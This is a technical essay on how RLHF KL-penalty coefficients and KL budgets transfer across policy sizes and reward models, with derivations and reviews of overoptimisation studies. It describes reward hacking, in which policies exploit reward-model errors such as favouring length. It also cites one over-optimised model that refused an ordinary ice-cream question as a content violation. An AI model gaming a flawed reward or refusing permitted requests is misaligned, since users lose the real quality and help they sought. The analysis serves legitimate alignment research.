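# Whether KL penalty settings transfer across model size and reward models in RLHF

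## KL penalties in RLHF and what it means for a setting to transfer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, to make the model follow instructions or do a task such as summarising well. RLHF rewards responses that people would probably prefer, and usually penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift, and the KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often tune β on a small model and reuse the value on a large one, or keep it after replacing the reward model that scores responses, although the old value may no longer be a good one.

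### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models using the standard RLHF sequence. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to prompts and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

The next step produces a reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a second network learned to score responses so that the preferred one in each pair comes out higher. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, training minimises

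$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer y⁺.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model in training, known at this stage as the policy, writes responses to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy begins as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference policy. Training maximises

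$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

or, in words, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref. To estimate the divergence, one samples responses from the policy and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The result is zero while the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference policy would seldom write. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A language model assigns probability token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the log ratio for a whole response is the sum over its tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues charge the penalty at each token.

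Best-of-n sampling illustrates how large a nat is. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, which moves the distribution by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses moves it about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000 moves it only about 10 (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

### Overoptimisation

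A reward model is an estimate of what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which is the learned score that training maximises, from the gold reward, a stand-in for true quality used to check the proxy. Tracking true quality through a whole run would take a great many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both rewards.

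Plotted against KL divergence, proxy reward and gold reward start at the same point. Proxy reward keeps climbing as the policy drifts, while gold reward climbs less steeply, peaks and then falls. Training past that peak is overoptimisation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already reported it with human labellers, who compared reference summaries with the output of policies trained at a range of KL coefficients. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, to the point where the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. A recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. This consistency concerns the shape of the curve. A developer who wants to reuse a setting also needs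 to know whether the peak occurs at the same KL divergence for every model, which the shape alone doesn't establish.

The fall happens because a reward model learns from a limited range of responses and the policy moves out of that range. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped improving them. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on a supervised alternative to the reinforcement learning step, gives an example from a model trained with a KL coefficient of zero. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards. It gave much the same reply to nearly every question in a set of adversarial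 prompts.

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, gives this reason for the penalty and two others. The penalty rewards variety, which discourages the policy from settling on a single response. It also kept the text coherent and on topic in tasks where labellers judged only style.

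The KL penalty does not correct the reward model, though. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", since the policy still maximises a flawed score, only within a smaller region. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to other training settings. If it holds, β selects a point on the curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and tuning β means looking for the peak.

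Whether KL settings transfer matters mainly when a learned reward model does the scoring. In *Lecture 10* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert says that overoptimisation is much less of a problem when the reward is verifiable, such as when it comes from checking that an answer is correct or a test passes, and that many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty altogether.

### Two settings and two changes

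A developer can aim for the peak in either of two ways. One is to fix β and accept whatever drift results. The other is to fix the drift itself, by setting a KL budget: the total divergence that a run may reach. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the problem in this second form, with K as the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\le K$$

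Here r̂ is the proxy reward. They describe fixing a budget in advance as the consensus recipe from research on overoptimisation.

In theory, setting a KL coefficient β is equivalent to setting a KL budget, because for a given reward model and reference policy, each β has an exact optimum at one particular KL divergence. In practice, runs stop after a limited number of updates and may not reach that optimum, so reusing a coefficient does not guarantee the same divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hit a target divergence.

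The policy may get larger, or the reward model may be replaced, perhaps by one that is bigger or trained on more comparisons. This makes four separate questions, because each of the two settings may or may not transfer across each change.

| Setting carried over | Larger policy, same reward model | Different reward model, same policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | Is the β tuned on the small policy still close to the best for the large one? | Is the β tuned against the old reward model still close to the best against the new one? |
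| KL budget | Does gold reward peak at about the same KL divergence for both policies? | Does gold reward peak at about the same KL divergence under both reward models? |

The best KL budget and the best β need not transfer together. If a new reward model ranks responses exactly as the old one did but multiplies every score by ten, the best budget is unchanged while the old β is ten times too weak. A reward model that stays accurate further from the reference policy may justify a larger budget, even if its scores have the same spread as before. Policy size could also make one setting transfer without the other. A small and a large policy might perform best at the same KL divergence but move different distances towards it when trained with the same β for the same number of steps.

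Experiments do not always separate these questions. Stiennon and colleagues, in their summarisation work, always used a reward model and policy of the same size, so moving from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters changed both. If a setting failed after such a move, it would be unclear which change was responsible. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion, partly to make the effect of policy size easier to see.

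### Transfer loss

"Close to the best" needs a measure. Call the situation in which the developer tuned the setting the source, and the one in which they reuse it the target. Write G(s) for the gold reward that a run in the target reaches with setting s. Then

$$\text{transfer loss}=G(s^{*}_{\text{target}})-G(s^{*}_{\text{source}})$$

where s*_source is the setting that came out best in the source and s*_target is the one that a full sweep in the target would find. (A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in the value of one setting.) Transfer loss is the gold reward that the developer gives up by not retuning. A setting transfers when this loss is small.

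The definition does not require the two best settings to be equal. Research on learning rates in pretraining, where reusing settings across model sizes has a longer history, also distinguishes a shift in the optimum from the resulting loss in performance. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) measure the distance between the optimal settings of a small and a very large model separately from the "transfer suboptimality gap", which is the performance lost by using the small model's optimum on the large one. Close to a smooth optimum, the gap grows with the square of the distance. In the model used in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026), an error of δ in the logarithm of the learning rate increases the loss by ½Hδ², where H measures how sharply the loss curve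 bends at its lowest point. If gold reward depended on β in the same way, a value wrong by a factor of four would reduce reward four times as much as one wrong by a factor of two. With H near zero, neither error would reduce reward much, and the setting would transfer even though the optimum had moved. If H grew with model size, the same error would reduce reward more on the larger model. Neither paper studied KL penalties, so they support the definition but provide no evidence about β.

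Setting β too low can reduce reward more than setting it too high by the same factor. *SuperHF* reports the reward reached by RLHF runs at ten coefficients from 0 to 0.4, with all other settings held fixed. The best score was −1.85, at 0.2. The score fell to −2.13 at 0.4, and all the scores from 0.25 to 0.4 were within 0.14 of one another. At 0.1 it fell to −2.77, hardly better than the −2.86 of a run with no penalty, because training became unstable at low coefficients. A developer who carried over a coefficient of 0.4 from another setup would therefore lose 0.28 in reward, while one who carried over 0.1 would lose 0.92. These figures are rough, because each is an average over 400 responses and the fixed settings came from the best earlier run, which may favour the coefficient used in that run. They are also scores from a reward model, not human judgements.

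How small a loss has to be depends on what we compare it with. Ghosh and colleagues compare it with the gap in best achievable performance between the model sizes, and call transfer fast when the loss shrinks faster than that gap as models grow. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) uses the same standard. For RLHF, the variation between repeated runs is a sensible second standard, since nobody can detect a loss smaller than the difference a new random seed makes.

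A large run that ends at the same KL divergence as the small one can also be mistaken for evidence of transfer. The match shows that the old β reproduced the old KL budget, but the best budget may have changed. KL divergence is also an imprecise measure of what a policy has learned. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a budget found with one method doesn't carry over to the other.

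A setting may also be said to transfer because training stayed stable, but training can be stable even when the penalty is much too strong. Lambert describes TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, in which a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. The final recipe set the penalty coefficient β to zero.

Whether β transfers matters because tuning it at full size takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning step for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model of Stiennon and colleagues took about 320 GPU-days, so trying ten values of β would have taken about 3,200. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that tuning β was important for performance. The usual solution is to tune on small runs and use the result at full size, but a setting that is best across several small sizes may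 not be best at larger ones. In one of the toy problems that Ghosh and colleagues constructed, the learning rate that was best for networks up to a width of 8,192 was clearly suboptimal for wider ones.

A common argument for other methods meant to reduce overoptimisation is that they need less tuning. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, suggest that larger reward models may be easier to tune. The value of this advantage depends on how much retuning the ordinary KL penalty needs, which in turn depends on the size of its transfer loss.

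## Why the same coefficient means different things for different reward scales

The training objective subtracts β times a KL divergence from a reward, so β is in units of reward per nat. The unit of reward differs between reward models.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x and let the policy assign any probabilities to the possible responses, provided they sum to one. The objective for that prompt is

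$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Add a Lagrange multiplier ν for the constraint on the sum, and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta-\nu=0$$

Solving for π gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

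With a KL penalty of coefficient β, the optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the result, and Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it as a starting point in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*. If one response scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies its relative odds by e^{1/β}, which is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

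Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the policy, because a constant added to every score cancels against Z(x). Multiplying all rewards by c gives the same policy as dividing β by c, since exp(cr/β) equals exp(r/(β/c)). *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) expresses the same equivalence by dividing the whole objective by the reward scale a, which turns a KL coefficient λ into a relative penalty of λ/a.

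In an extreme example, *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models so that each word's probability would better predict how long people look at it. The reward was the negative mean squared error of the predicted reading times, in milliseconds, and the errors ran into the thousands. They tried coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, far above the usual range in RLHF, and attributed this to the size of the reward. If they had measured reading times in seconds, the squared errors would have been a million times smaller, and a coefficient of 0.0005 would have had the same effect as 500. Their method differs from RLHF in other ways (the KL divergence runs from the reference model to the trained one and averages over words), but the rescaling argument applies to any objective that subtracts a weighted penalty from a reward.

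### The Gaussian case

To get from a coefficient to a number of nats, one needs to know how the scores are distributed. Suppose that the reference policy's responses to a prompt have normally distributed scores with mean m and standard deviation σ. Multiplying that density by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives another normal distribution, with the same σ and a mean of m + σ²/β. Tilting depends on a response only through its score, so the KL divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between the two score distributions. For normal distributions of equal variance, this is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². Therefore

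$$\text{proxy gain}=\frac{\sigma^{2}}{\beta},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\sigma^{2}}{2\beta^{2}},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2K}}$$

where K is the KL budget that the developer wants the optimum to use. For a budget of 10 nats:

| σ | β that gives 10 nats | Proxy gain at 10 nats | KL divergence if β stays at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 2.5 nats |
| 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 10 nats |
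| 2 | 0.45 | 8.9 | 40 nats |

To keep drift at the intended level, β must grow in proportion to σ. If β stays fixed, drift grows with the square of σ, so a developer who tunes β against a reward model with σ = 1 and reuses it against one with σ = 2 gets four times the intended drift.

The formulas also imply that proxy reward rises in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, with a slope of σ√2. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this pattern at high divergences. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) traces the square-root relationship to the tails of the reward distribution under the reference policy, where the Gaussian assumption is weakest. At 10 nats the average score has moved 4.5 standard deviations, to a level that the reference policy would exceed about once in 260,000 responses. An estimate of σ from a few thousand samples is weak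 evidence about scores that rare. If the reward is pass-or-fail and the reference policy passes 10% of the time, the KL divergence of the optimum can never exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however small β is. If high scores are common enough that the average of exp(r/β) is infinite, no optimum exists. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularisation does not protect against reward errors with such heavy tails.

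Real prompts also differ in how widely their scores are spread. The average divergence over a set of prompts is the average of σ² divided by 2β², so prompts with widely spread scores account for most of it. A prompt with σ = 2 contributes 16 times as much divergence as one with σ = 0.5.

### What determines the spread of the scores

In principle, the loss used to train reward models fixes a unit for their scores, because it ties each score difference to a probability of preference. If a reward model is calibrated, so that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, it scores two responses 2.2 apart when 90% of labellers agree on the better one, and 0.4 apart when only 60% agree. Clear-cut comparisons and consistent labellers therefore lead to a larger σ.

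Many reward models are not calibrated. If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores reduces its loss further, so the size of the scores depends on when training stops. This is more likely with noise-free labels, which Gao and colleagues used: they always labeled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They corrected the proxy scores after the experiments by rescaling them to fit graded preferences on held-out data.

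A reward model's training data also affects how much its scores vary. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for one 2.8-billion-parameter policy and varied how many of the training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. The average variance of the scores for a given prompt was 0.314 when none of the comparisons came from the policy and 0.630 when all of them did, even though Razin and colleagues had normalised the reward models to a common scale. Since divergence at the optimum is proportional to variance, carrying β over from the 0.314 model to the 0.630 model would allow about twice the divergence.

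Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show how much β can change even when the ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same. They passed centred scores through a log-sigmoid function, which preserves their order but shrinks the differences among responses that already score well. They trained policies for 20,000 steps, which they found enough for convergence, and chose coefficients that let them compare policies at equal KL divergence. For a helpfulness reward model, the coefficients ran from 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed ones. No single conversion factor links the two sets. If the values pair off in order, the raw coefficient is about twice the transformed one where the penalty is strongest and more than four times where it is weakest. One would expect this if policies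 that drift further reach the region where the transformation compresses the scores.

σ also depends on the policy, because it measures the spread of rewards across the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one policy's likely responses and nearly identical rewards to another's. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time will have a small σ under almost any reward model.

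There is little evidence on how σ changes with policy size. Razin and colleagues measured reward variance for several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, with at most about 3 billion parameters. The policies differed in family and fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate size, and all were far smaller than the models that are expensive to retune. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives an indirect hint. It describes policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, that Anthropic trained against one reward model. Reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL divergence, and the slopes were similar across sizes. In the Gaussian case, equal slopes would mean equal σ. But a run's slope is shallower than σ√2 if some of its KL divergence comes from changes irrelevant to the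 reward, and some of the smaller policies trained unstably, so the similar slopes are weak evidence that σ is constant across sizes.

### What normalisation corrects

Developers often normalise rewards before or during training, and the methods differ in what they do to β.

Centring subtracts the average score, which changes neither the optimal policy nor the reward scale. It matters only when the code also assigns fixed rewards. Ivison and colleagues give a large negative reward, such as −10, to responses cut off at the length limit. This is a mild penalty if ordinary responses score around −8 and a severe one if they score around 5.

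Dividing rewards by a standard deviation measured once, before training, corrects for scale. OpenAI's 2019 code for Ziegler and colleagues did this, according to Hugging Face's detailed reproduction, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). The code sampled responses from the original language model, scored them, and chose a multiplier and an offset that gave the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A β tuned after this step should carry over to a reward model whose scores differ only in units. However, the variance over a whole dataset includes differences between prompts, which don't affect the optimum. If half the variance comes from some prompts scoring higher than others, the average variance within a prompt is only 0.5 after normalisation, and a β of 0.22 gives a KL of 5 nats instead of 10. A new reward model with a different split would need a different β. The multiplier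 also goes out of date when the developer changes the reference policy.

Whitening rescales values within each batch during training, and its effect depends on whether the code has already added the KL penalty to the reward. OpenAI's code added the penalty first, so whitening divided the score and the penalty by the same number and left their ratio unchanged. Whitening advantages, which are estimates of how much better a token turned out than expected, also preserves this ratio if the reward used to compute them already includes the penalty. This kind of whitening keeps the size of the updates steady but does not make β comparable between reward models. Developers may choose among these options for stability alone, since *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that only certain combinations of reward scaling, normalisation and clipping converged.

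Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is commonly used to train reasoning models, draws several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty is not part of this calculation. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore has no effect, and in the Gaussian case the optimum is at 1/(2β²) nats for any σ. In the original reward units, the effective coefficient is β times the group's standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt and is a noisy estimate when groups are small. If all the responses in a group are about equally good, the division magnifies small differences in reward, including reward model errors, while the penalty stays the same.

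Even with the reward scale removed, a default β may be a poor choice. *GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a verifiable reward to train a model to locate buttons and other elements in screenshots. Accuracy was 83.4% with the default β of 0.04, 84.7% with no penalty, and 85.6% with a β of 0.0001. These differences may be partly noise. In a variant that also scaled the penalty by the reward, accuracy was 77.5% with a β of 0.000001, although a penalty that small should behave much like no penalty.

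At best, these methods make a given β produce the same KL divergence under two reward models, but that divergence may not be the best for both.

### Where the penalty goes, and how long the responses are

In most PPO implementations, the penalty is part of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score is added at the last token and each token has its own share of the penalty. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term in the loss, next to normalised advantages, so the same coefficient has a different meaning. With σ = 2, a β of 0.45 inside the reward puts the optimum at a KL of 10 nats. In GRPO, which divides the rewards by 2, the same β in the loss puts it at 2.5 nats.

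The two placements can also produce different gradients. When the penalty is in the reward, an early token is penalized in part for the later drift it leads to. A loss term differentiated token by token, with the sampled text held fixed, leaves out those later effects. Matching the scales may therefore not be enough to make the two methods equivalent.

Response length matters because a summed penalty grows with the number of tokens, but the score does not. A budget of 10 nats allows an average of 0.2 nats per token in a 50-token summary and 0.02 in a 500-token answer. If σ is the same, reusing a β tuned on summaries for long answers would set the same target for total drift but allow far less change in each token's probabilities.

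Some implementations average the penalty over tokens instead of summing it. For a response of T tokens, an averaged penalty with coefficient β equals a summed one with coefficient β/T. To hold the optimum at 10 nats with σ = 1, the coefficient has to be 0.22 with summing, 22 with averaging over 100 tokens, and about 220 with averaging over 1,000. Copying 0.22 from code that sums into code that averages would nearly remove the penalty. Averaging also weakens the penalty as responses grow longer, so a policy can reduce its penalty for drifting by padding its answers with tokens that the reference policy would have written. Reward models that favour length already encourage longer responses. Changing the policy size can also change the strength of the penalty if the larger policy tends to write longer or shorter responses.

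### Why short runs can hide the effect

Ivison and colleagues' experience seems to contradict much of this. Their reward models had very different output ranges, yet they did not normalise rewards, and they describe PPO as "quite robust to such variation". This is an implementation note, and they did not test the claim by varying only the reward scale. But they trained many policies against many reward models, so the theory has to account for their experience.

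Part of the answer may be that reward ranges can differ by an offset as well as by spread. One reward model might score responses between −6 and −2 and another between 3 and 7, but if the scores differ only by that offset, the optimum is the same, apart from the treatment of truncated responses. Ivison and colleagues also started the value model, which PPO uses to predict rewards, as a copy of the reward model, so its predictions were on the right scale from the beginning.

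The other part is convergence, since a run may end long before it reaches the optimum that the formulas describe. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, where the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Early updates therefore follow the reward alone. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. As a crude approximation, let K₀ be the divergence that a run would reach in its allotted steps with no penalty. Then

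$$K_{\text{end}}\approx\min\!\Big(K_{0},\;\frac{\sigma^{2}}{2\beta^{2}}\Big)$$

Real runs slow down gradually as they approach the optimum. Suppose K₀ is 20 nats and β is 0.05, the value Ivison and colleagues used in most of their runs. The optimum is 50 nats for σ = 0.5 and 800 nats for σ = 2, so both runs stop near 20 and the reward scale appears not to matter. If β were 0.22, the optima would be 2.5 and 40 nats. The first run would settle at 2.5 while the second still reached 20, so the reward scale would matter a great deal.

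The KL penalty was too weak to matter in Anthropic's runs in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used a β of 0.001, and KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by at most about 0.1 points. With σ = 1, the optimal KL divergence would have been 500,000 nats. The paper suggests the penalty might have been unnecessary.

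This explanation also requires that the speed of training not depend on the reward scale. Ivison and colleagues whitened their advantages, which removes most of the dependence while the penalty is still small. They also used a version of Adam, an optimiser for which multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes almost no difference. Gao and colleagues cited this property of Adam as their reason for thinking that rescaling the rewards would not have affected their own runs. However, most of those runs had no KL penalty, and with a penalty, rescaling the reward multiplies only part of the loss. Neither whitening nor Adam helps when a reward model barely distinguishes between the policy's likely responses for reasons other than its units. Razin and colleagues prove that, as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power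 −1/3.

Early stopping cannot be the full explanation, because Ivison and colleagues also found that tuning β mattered and that its best value differed between two reward models, which could not have happened if the penalty had no effect. The penalty probably slowed their runs but did not bring them to the optimum, so a mismatch in scale had a smaller effect than the formulas imply. One could test this by multiplying a single reward model's scores by 1, 2 and 4 at a fixed β and comparing runs of one epoch with runs trained to convergence. If this explanation is right, a developer who trains to convergence should change β in proportion to σ. One who stops early should take at least as much care to carry over the learning rate and the number of steps, because these affect how far the policy drifts more than β does.

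## How the best KL budget depends on the reward model

Even after a developer corrects for reward scale, the old β suits a new reward model only if gold reward peaks at the same KL divergence under both reward models. The experiments suggest that the peak often shifts. It tends to occur at a higher KL divergence when the reward model is more reliable. How much gold reward a developer loses by ignoring the shift depends on how sharply gold reward falls on either side of its peak.

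### A formula for the gold reward curve

Gao and colleagues first studied this question by using PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. They set the KL penalty to zero, so reward scale had little influence on the results, and a shift in the peak along the KL axis would not be due to the units of the scores.

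They measured drift as d = √KL and found that gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient a determines how fast gold reward rises early in training, and b determines how strongly further drift erodes the gain. (Gao and colleagues call these α and β, but β is the KL coefficient here.) The same value of a worked for all the proxies, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of their parameter count. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the policy leaving the range of responses that the reward model learned from, so they interpret the fall in b as a sign that larger reward models are more robust outside that range.

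The position of the peak follows from setting the derivative to zero:

$$a-b-b\log d=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*}=e^{a/b-1},\qquad K^{*}=e^{2(a/b-1)},\qquad R(d^{*})=b\,d^{*}$$

A modest decrease in b raises the best budget K* considerably, because b is in the denominator of an exponent. The a/b values in this table are illustrative, not estimates from the paper. The third column uses the Gaussian formula β = σ/√(2K) with σ = 1.

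| a/b | Best KL budget | Matching β | Peak gold reward, if a = 1 | Share of the peak gain kept with a budget of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 nats | 0.26 | 1.4 | 82% |
| 2.5 | 20 nats | 0.16 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 3 | 55 nats | 0.10 | 2.5 | 91% |

A developer who tunes a budget of 20 nats on the middle reward model and keeps it gives up 9% of the available gain after switching to the better reward model, and 18% after switching to the worse one. Reusing a budget is therefore safer when the new reward model is better than the old one.

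Gao and colleagues chose the formula empirically, after trying several. It cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives with a finite slope there fitted or extrapolated less well, or needed an extra parameter. The corresponding formula for best-of-n sampling, d(a − bd), passed a stricter test, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Both formulas come from one family of models and one set of prompts, with a gold model in place of people. The exponent also magnifies errors. If the true b were 10% lower than the 0.4 that gives the middle row, the best budget would be 35 nats instead of 20. The evidence supports the direction of the shift much better than any particular number of nats.

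### The cost of a wrong budget

Gao and colleagues did not calculate a transfer loss, but their formula implies one. Let a run end at k times the best distance, so that d = k·d*. Substituting gives

$$\frac{R(k\,d^{*})}{R(d^{*})}=k\,(1-\log k)$$

Because a and b cancel out, this formula implies that ending at twice the best distance loses the same fraction of the gain under every reward model. The absolute loss is larger when the reward model is good, because there is more to gain.

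Expressing the loss in terms of β requires knowing how β affects distance. In the Gaussian case, the distance d at the optimum is proportional to 1/β, so doubling β halves it. The next table combines this idealised relation with the empirical fit. No one, including Gao and colleagues, has measured the values in its last column.

| β used, relative to the best β | KL reached, relative to the best KL | Share of the peak gain kept |
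|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1/16 | 60% |
| 2 times | 1/4 | 85% |
| 1.25 times | 0.64 | 98% |
| 0.8 times | 1.6 | 97% |
| 0.5 times | 4 | 61% |
| 0.37 times | 7.4 | 0% |

Errors of 20 or 25% in β hardly matter. For small errors, the share of the gain lost is about δ²/2, where δ is the error in log β. The same quadratic rule applies to learning rates near their optimum. Larger errors do more harm when β is too low than when it is too high. Doubling the right β keeps about 85% of the gain, but halving it keeps only about 61%, and at 37% of the right β the policy ends no better than it began. The *SuperHF* sweep showed the same asymmetry, but because training was unstable at low coefficients.

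These figures depend on the formula. With the best-of-n formula, the share kept is k(2 − k), so doubling β keeps 75% and halving it keeps nothing. It isn't obvious which formula describes a policy that has converged under a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues fitted the PPO formula to runs with no penalty, where much of the KL came from changes that did not raise the reward. Exponential tilting, the theoretical optimum, has no such wasted KL, and in that respect it is closer to best-of-n. Setting β too low could therefore lose more than the table indicates.

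Early stopping has the opposite effect, because β then has little influence on how far the policy moves, and halving β loses much less than 39%. The KL column is more reliable than the β column because it doesn't depend on convergence.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

The fit does not explain why some reward models tolerate more drift than others. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler setting for studying this because it uses only the ranking of the responses. If the best n still differs between two reward models, reward scale can't be the cause.

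Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what the best n does depend on. Sort a prompt's possible responses by proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of those at quantile u, where u = 1 is the highest score. The expected quality of the best of n is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du$$

The weight n·u^(n−1) moves towards u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, which is a KL of 3.2 nats, about half of the weight is above the 99th percentile. As the budget grows, quality therefore depends on a smaller fraction of the responses, and it can fall with n only if Q decreases near u = 1. A reward model may rank 99% of responses well and still have a small best budget because the remaining 1% includes bad responses with very high scores.

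Whether Q turns down depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues treat the proxy score as true quality, which is bounded, plus an independent error:

- With Gaussian errors, a higher score always means better expected quality. Quality rises towards its maximum as n grows, and there is no finite best budget.
- With Laplace errors, which produce large values more often, quality rises and then levels off.
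- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student-t distribution, an extreme score is eventually more likely to come from a large error than from a good response. Quality returns to the average of the reference policy, so if some amount of selection helps, a finite best budget exists.

In the heavy-tailed case, a stronger correlation between score and quality moves the peak and makes the later fall smaller, but does not eliminate the fall. Gao and colleagues made the related argument that if a proxy equals gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and gold reward is normally distributed, gold reward must rise whenever proxy reward does. Gold reward fell in their experiments, so their reward models' errors must have had some other form.

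A reward model's errors may also depend on the quality of the response. In simulations where the errors were Gaussian but largest for the worst responses, selection sometimes ended up doing worse than random choice. One of the failing reward models still had a rank accuracy of 0.828, which shows that the best KL budget can be small even when average accuracy is high.

Gui and colleagues found that such failures were uncommon on real data. They tested 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and quality fell in only a few, all of which involved writing code. But 32 responses amount to only 2.5 nats of KL, and quality that rises up to 2.5 nats may still fall at 10. PPO runs often go well beyond that.

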